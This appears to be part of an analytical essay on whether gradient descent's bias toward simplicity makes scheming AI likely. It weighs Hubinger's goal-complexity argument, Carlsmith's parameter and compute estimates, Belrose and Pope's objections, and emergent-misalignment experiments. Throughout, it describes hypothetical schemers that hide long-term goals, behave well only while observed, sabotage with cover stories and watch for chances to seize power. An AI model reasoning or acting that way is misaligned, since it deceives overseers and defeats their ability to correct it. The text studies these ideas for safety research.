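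*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with only half a billion parameters, and from a change as small as a single rank-1 adapter. Models trained on its improved data gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% before. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one topic. None combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour on other topics, so adjusting the learning rate was evidently not enough to steer this model to the narrow solution.

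People disagree about how broad the misbehaviour is. Some readers of the forum post objected that moving from one kind of advice to another hardly counts as broad. Soligo answered that the team defines domains by subject, so a model that goes from recommending the wrong vitamin to giving harmful answers on non-medical questions has crossed domains. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that longer test questions substantially change how much misalignment the standard benchmark detects. This may explain much of the disagreement over whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents the effect.

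These results are the best evidence for the second premise in language models, but they fall short of what the argument about scheming requires. The models misbehaved openly rather than concealing a goal. Experts surveyed before publication also failed to predict the results, so no theory of simplicity had given them a reliable forecast. Soligo and colleagues could measure efficiency and stability only after training both solutions, although researchers could now use the same measures to predict new cases.

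The bias towards general solutions could also help developers. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, suggests in an interview introduced by Qureshi that narrow training on good examples may produce broadly good behaviour. If being helpful in general is easier to learn than being helpful only when observed, the second premise would count against scheming.

### Is a schemer's goal simpler?

For the third premise, Hubinger imagines a network made of three parts: a model of the world, a procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself. If $C$ is the length of the code for each part,

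$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{world}} + C_{\text{search}} + C_{\text{goal}}$$

All the candidates need about the same knowledge and planning ability to do well, so the difference in their complexity comes from how they specify a goal. A network like Jesus has to store the developers' goal in full, and one like Luther has to store a reliable way of finding out what that goal is. A network like Pascal, which schemes, can have the simplest possible long-term goal, and its code stays about the same length however complicated the developers' wishes become. Hubinger therefore concludes that the scheming network eventually becomes the simplest.

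A schemer must also know what the developers want, or it could not imitate a well-behaved system. Hubinger argues that it can work this out each time it runs, in its activations (the temporary values a network computes for each input), using general knowledge that all the candidates need anyway. This adds running time but does not add to the code stored in the network's weights.

A commenter on another of Hubinger's posts, *Sticky goals* (2022), objected that an aligned system could use the same trick. Its goal could be "do what training rewards", with the details worked out at run time, and that goal does not look much more complicated than the schemer's. After a conversation with Hubinger, the commenter withdrew the objection for the case where simplicity is all that matters. The network's built-in model of the world might then be little more than the laws of physics, with almost everything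 else worked out at run time. Specifying the intended goal from so little would take a long description. But this network is very unlike a language model, which already has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness when its developers begin to train it to behave well.

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, so leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most about one millionth of the model. Even this overestimates the saving, because a schemer also needs a concept of honesty. The simpler goal saves only on the parameters needed to turn one existing concept, rather than another, into a goal.

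To estimate how many extra parameters a more complex goal needs, Carlsmith supposes that the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a million billion. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, aiming at an average concept takes at most about 50 more parameters than aiming at the simplest. Carlsmith considers this difference, one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters, very small.

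Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why gradient descent favours simplicity. If simpler algorithms win because they free parameters for other work, as Carlsmith suggests, saving 50 out of a trillion would hardly matter. But if the probability of a solution halves with each extra bit, as under a prior that weights programs by length, an advantage of 50 bits multiplies the odds by $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Hubinger reasons this way in describing alignment as some number of "bits underwater". A gap of 10 bits might be easy to overcome, whereas 10,000 would require very different training methods. Carlsmith's calculation therefore does not show that the advantage is negligible if the volume explanation is right. It also does not show that the advantage exists, because nobody knows how a real network would encode either goal.

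If simplicity has such a strong effect, it should also determine which goal a schemer ends up with. Carlsmith points out that a system trained to collect gold coins might then aim to maximise hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal, even though hydrogen played no part in its training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, and the maze agents give some reason to be, since their preferences depended on what they had learned to seek earlier. One could add that concepts used often in training are simpler to turn into goals, but this also favours the intended goal, which training uses constantly.

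Belrose and Pope reject the division into parts that the calculation depends on. They attribute it to "goal realism", the view that a network has a true goal, stored somewhere, that explains its behaviour. They instead defend "goal reductionism", the view that a network learns many habits that apply in different situations, and that a goal is a convenient summary of them. They also argue that keeping a general planning engine with a replaceable goal would be inefficient, because the network would have to retain information that is useless for its current task but might serve some other goal, and it could not take full advantage of task-specific shortcuts.

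They add that a stored objective need not govern a system's overall behavior. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose several plans for an operation, and another program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given more and more plans to choose from, the program would end up choosing strange ones that happen to score well, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It would not start picking plans to blackmail the hospital's administrators into cancelling all future surgery.

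This is a strong objection to the three-part calculation but a weaker one to the possibility of scheming. People have tangled motives too, but they can still form an explicit plan, such as buying a ticket because they want to visit New York. In the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, changing a few numbers could redirect the mouse, but it was hard to say whether those numbers encoded a goal or a belief. A network could therefore have partly separate goals without a slot that holds only goals.

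Belrose and Pope also argue that the known inductive biases are evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it can get away with scheming. A schemer may therefore be more complex than an honest system by the smoothness measures of simplicity, even if its code is shorter. No experiment has compared the two for an advanced system, so the third premise rests on intuition about which measure applies.

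### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer has to work out that it should behave well before it starts on a task, while a system that wants what its developers want can start at once. Hubinger accepts that this makes schemers slower, but doubts that a preference for speed will prevent scheming. The evidence comes from translation models of different sizes, where those just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data and larger ones did better. Hubinger infers that selecting for speed will produce systems that generalise badly, so developers will favour simplicity instead.

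The inference is questionable because the experiment varied model size, not the number of steps the models took. A model with few parameters would count as simple by Carlsmith's preferred measure, so the result could just as well be evidence against favouring networks that are simple in this sense as against favouring fast ones.

Carlsmith compares the extra computation that scheming requires with the parameters that a simpler goal saves. If a network with 1,000 layers performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and a schemer needs ten of them to decide to behave well, scheming uses about 0.1% of the available computation. A simpler goal would save only 0.0001% of the model's parameters, even on the generous estimate that it saves a million. Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra computation matters more than the saved parameters.

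But the two percentages are hard to compare, because 0.1% of a network's computation may matter more or less than 0.1% of its parameters. Carlsmith also notes that a network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with other work, or store the conclusion instead of deriving it each time. For a system that reasons at length before answering, ten extra steps would be a much smaller share of the total. Both effects could also be too small to influence training, compared with ordinary choices such as when to stop.

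Deciding to scheme may take less computation than any other part of scheming. A schemer also has to keep checking whether an apparent opportunity to seize power is real or a trap. If it sabotages work in the meantime, it needs cover stories that stay consistent under scrutiny. Carlsmith thinks developers could make this extra work harder by giving systems less time, making them plan in readable text, and setting more convincing traps. These measures would have to avoid making the systems much less useful.

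### How training might get there

In the version for high path dependence, Hubinger considers which series of changes is easiest for gradient descent, rather than comparing finished networks. The argument starts with a network that has learned some rough proxies, such as a preference for the right-hand side of the screen. Improving these proxies brings diminishing gains, while learning about the world, including the training process, keeps improving performance. The network therefore probably learns what its developers want before its own goals match.

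Gradient descent could then keep correcting the proxies one at a time, or replace them with a pointer to what the developers want. Hubinger compares the pointer to a duckling's rule for finding its mother, "follow the first thing you see". The rule is short but sometimes wrong, and each exception takes further training to correct. The remaining option is to extend the proxies into the distant future. A system whose goal is to get gold coins in the current episode would become one whose goal is to get gold coins for all time. It would then infer that it should please its developers for now, so this single change would make it perform as well as its understanding allows.

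Carlsmith objects that gradient descent cannot make this change in one jump, because it takes small steps that each have to reduce the loss. Caring about gold coins over a slightly longer period may bring no benefit until the system looks far enough ahead for scheming to make sense. Algorithms that are useless until complete face the same obstacle in the low-hanging fruit argument. Carlsmith does not rule out a gradual route, since a network with very many weights can change in many directions.

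The intended goal may also be close to what the system has already learned. If a system has learned to collect round gold objects, narrowing that goal to gold coins looks like at least as small a change as extending it to cover all future time. Training has pushed the system towards the intended goal from the start, so it would be surprising if that goal were always the harder one to reach.

There is good evidence for path dependence in some small or medium-sized networks. Retraining BERT with a different seed changed how it handled unfamiliar sentences, and Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from an earlier stage of training. But Hubinger's story requires an agent to start pursuing a new target as a means to an old one. The maze agents did not do this, and kept their earlier preferences as ordinary habits.

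*Sticky goals* proposes training an agent to build houses out of diamond in the video game Minecraft, then rewarding it only for collecting diamonds. If the agent goes back to building houses when it gets the chance, it may have been collecting diamonds for the sake of its old goal. One commenter offered to bet at ten to one that the agent would mostly not build houses. Hubinger agreed that this was the likelier result but thought the experiment worth running. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the agent might be unable to plan and therefore unable to treat diamonds as a means to an end.

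The two versions of the argument depend on different facts about training. Evidence that networks keep early goals supports the version based on paths, but it weakens the claim that training finds the simplest solution regardless of history. Evidence that all runs reach the same solution has the opposite effect. Training could still lie between the two cases, which Hubinger presents as simplified extremes.

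### How much weight simplicity can carry

The case for using simplicity to predict a system's goals is strongest where the bias is large and the intended goal is complicated. Networks sometimes learn an easy solution even when a harder one would score better, as Shah and colleagues' classifiers did, so a network might learn a simple goal that doesn't perfectly match the training data. Language models also generalised from narrow bad examples in a way few people expected. If the odds between solutions depend on differences in description length, measured in bits, a goal that is even slightly shorter to describe could be much more likely to be learned.

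However, the argument needs one measure of simplicity that both predicts what gradient descent learns and ranks a schemer's goal as simpler than the intended one. The experiments have not produced such a measure. In the mazes, colour channels and earlier training affected which target an agent learned, even when the targets were equally simple to describe. In language models, which solution was easier depended on what the model had already learned, so a model that has learned a great deal about people may adopt "be helpful" as easily as any long-term goal of its own.

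On balance, simplicity is a reason to study what systems learn beyond their training data, but a poor basis for predicting that they will scheme. Carlsmith reaches a similar view for different reasons. He gives arguments from simplicity little independent weight, but estimates a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than humans and knows it is in training. His concern comes mostly from the wide range of goals that could motivate scheming. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Carlsmith's is conditional on training having already produced a system with coherent goals.

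Researchers could adapt Soligo and colleagues' method to test the third premise. They could train two copies of a language model to behave identically on the same tasks, one with a hidden long-term goal that leads it to behave well and the other without. They could then measure which copy reaches a given loss with the smaller change to its weights, and whether ordinary training removes the goal from the first copy or produces it in the second. Because the researchers would put the goal in by hand, the experiment could not show how often schemers arise. But it would replace guesses about the length of a goal with a measurement in a real network.
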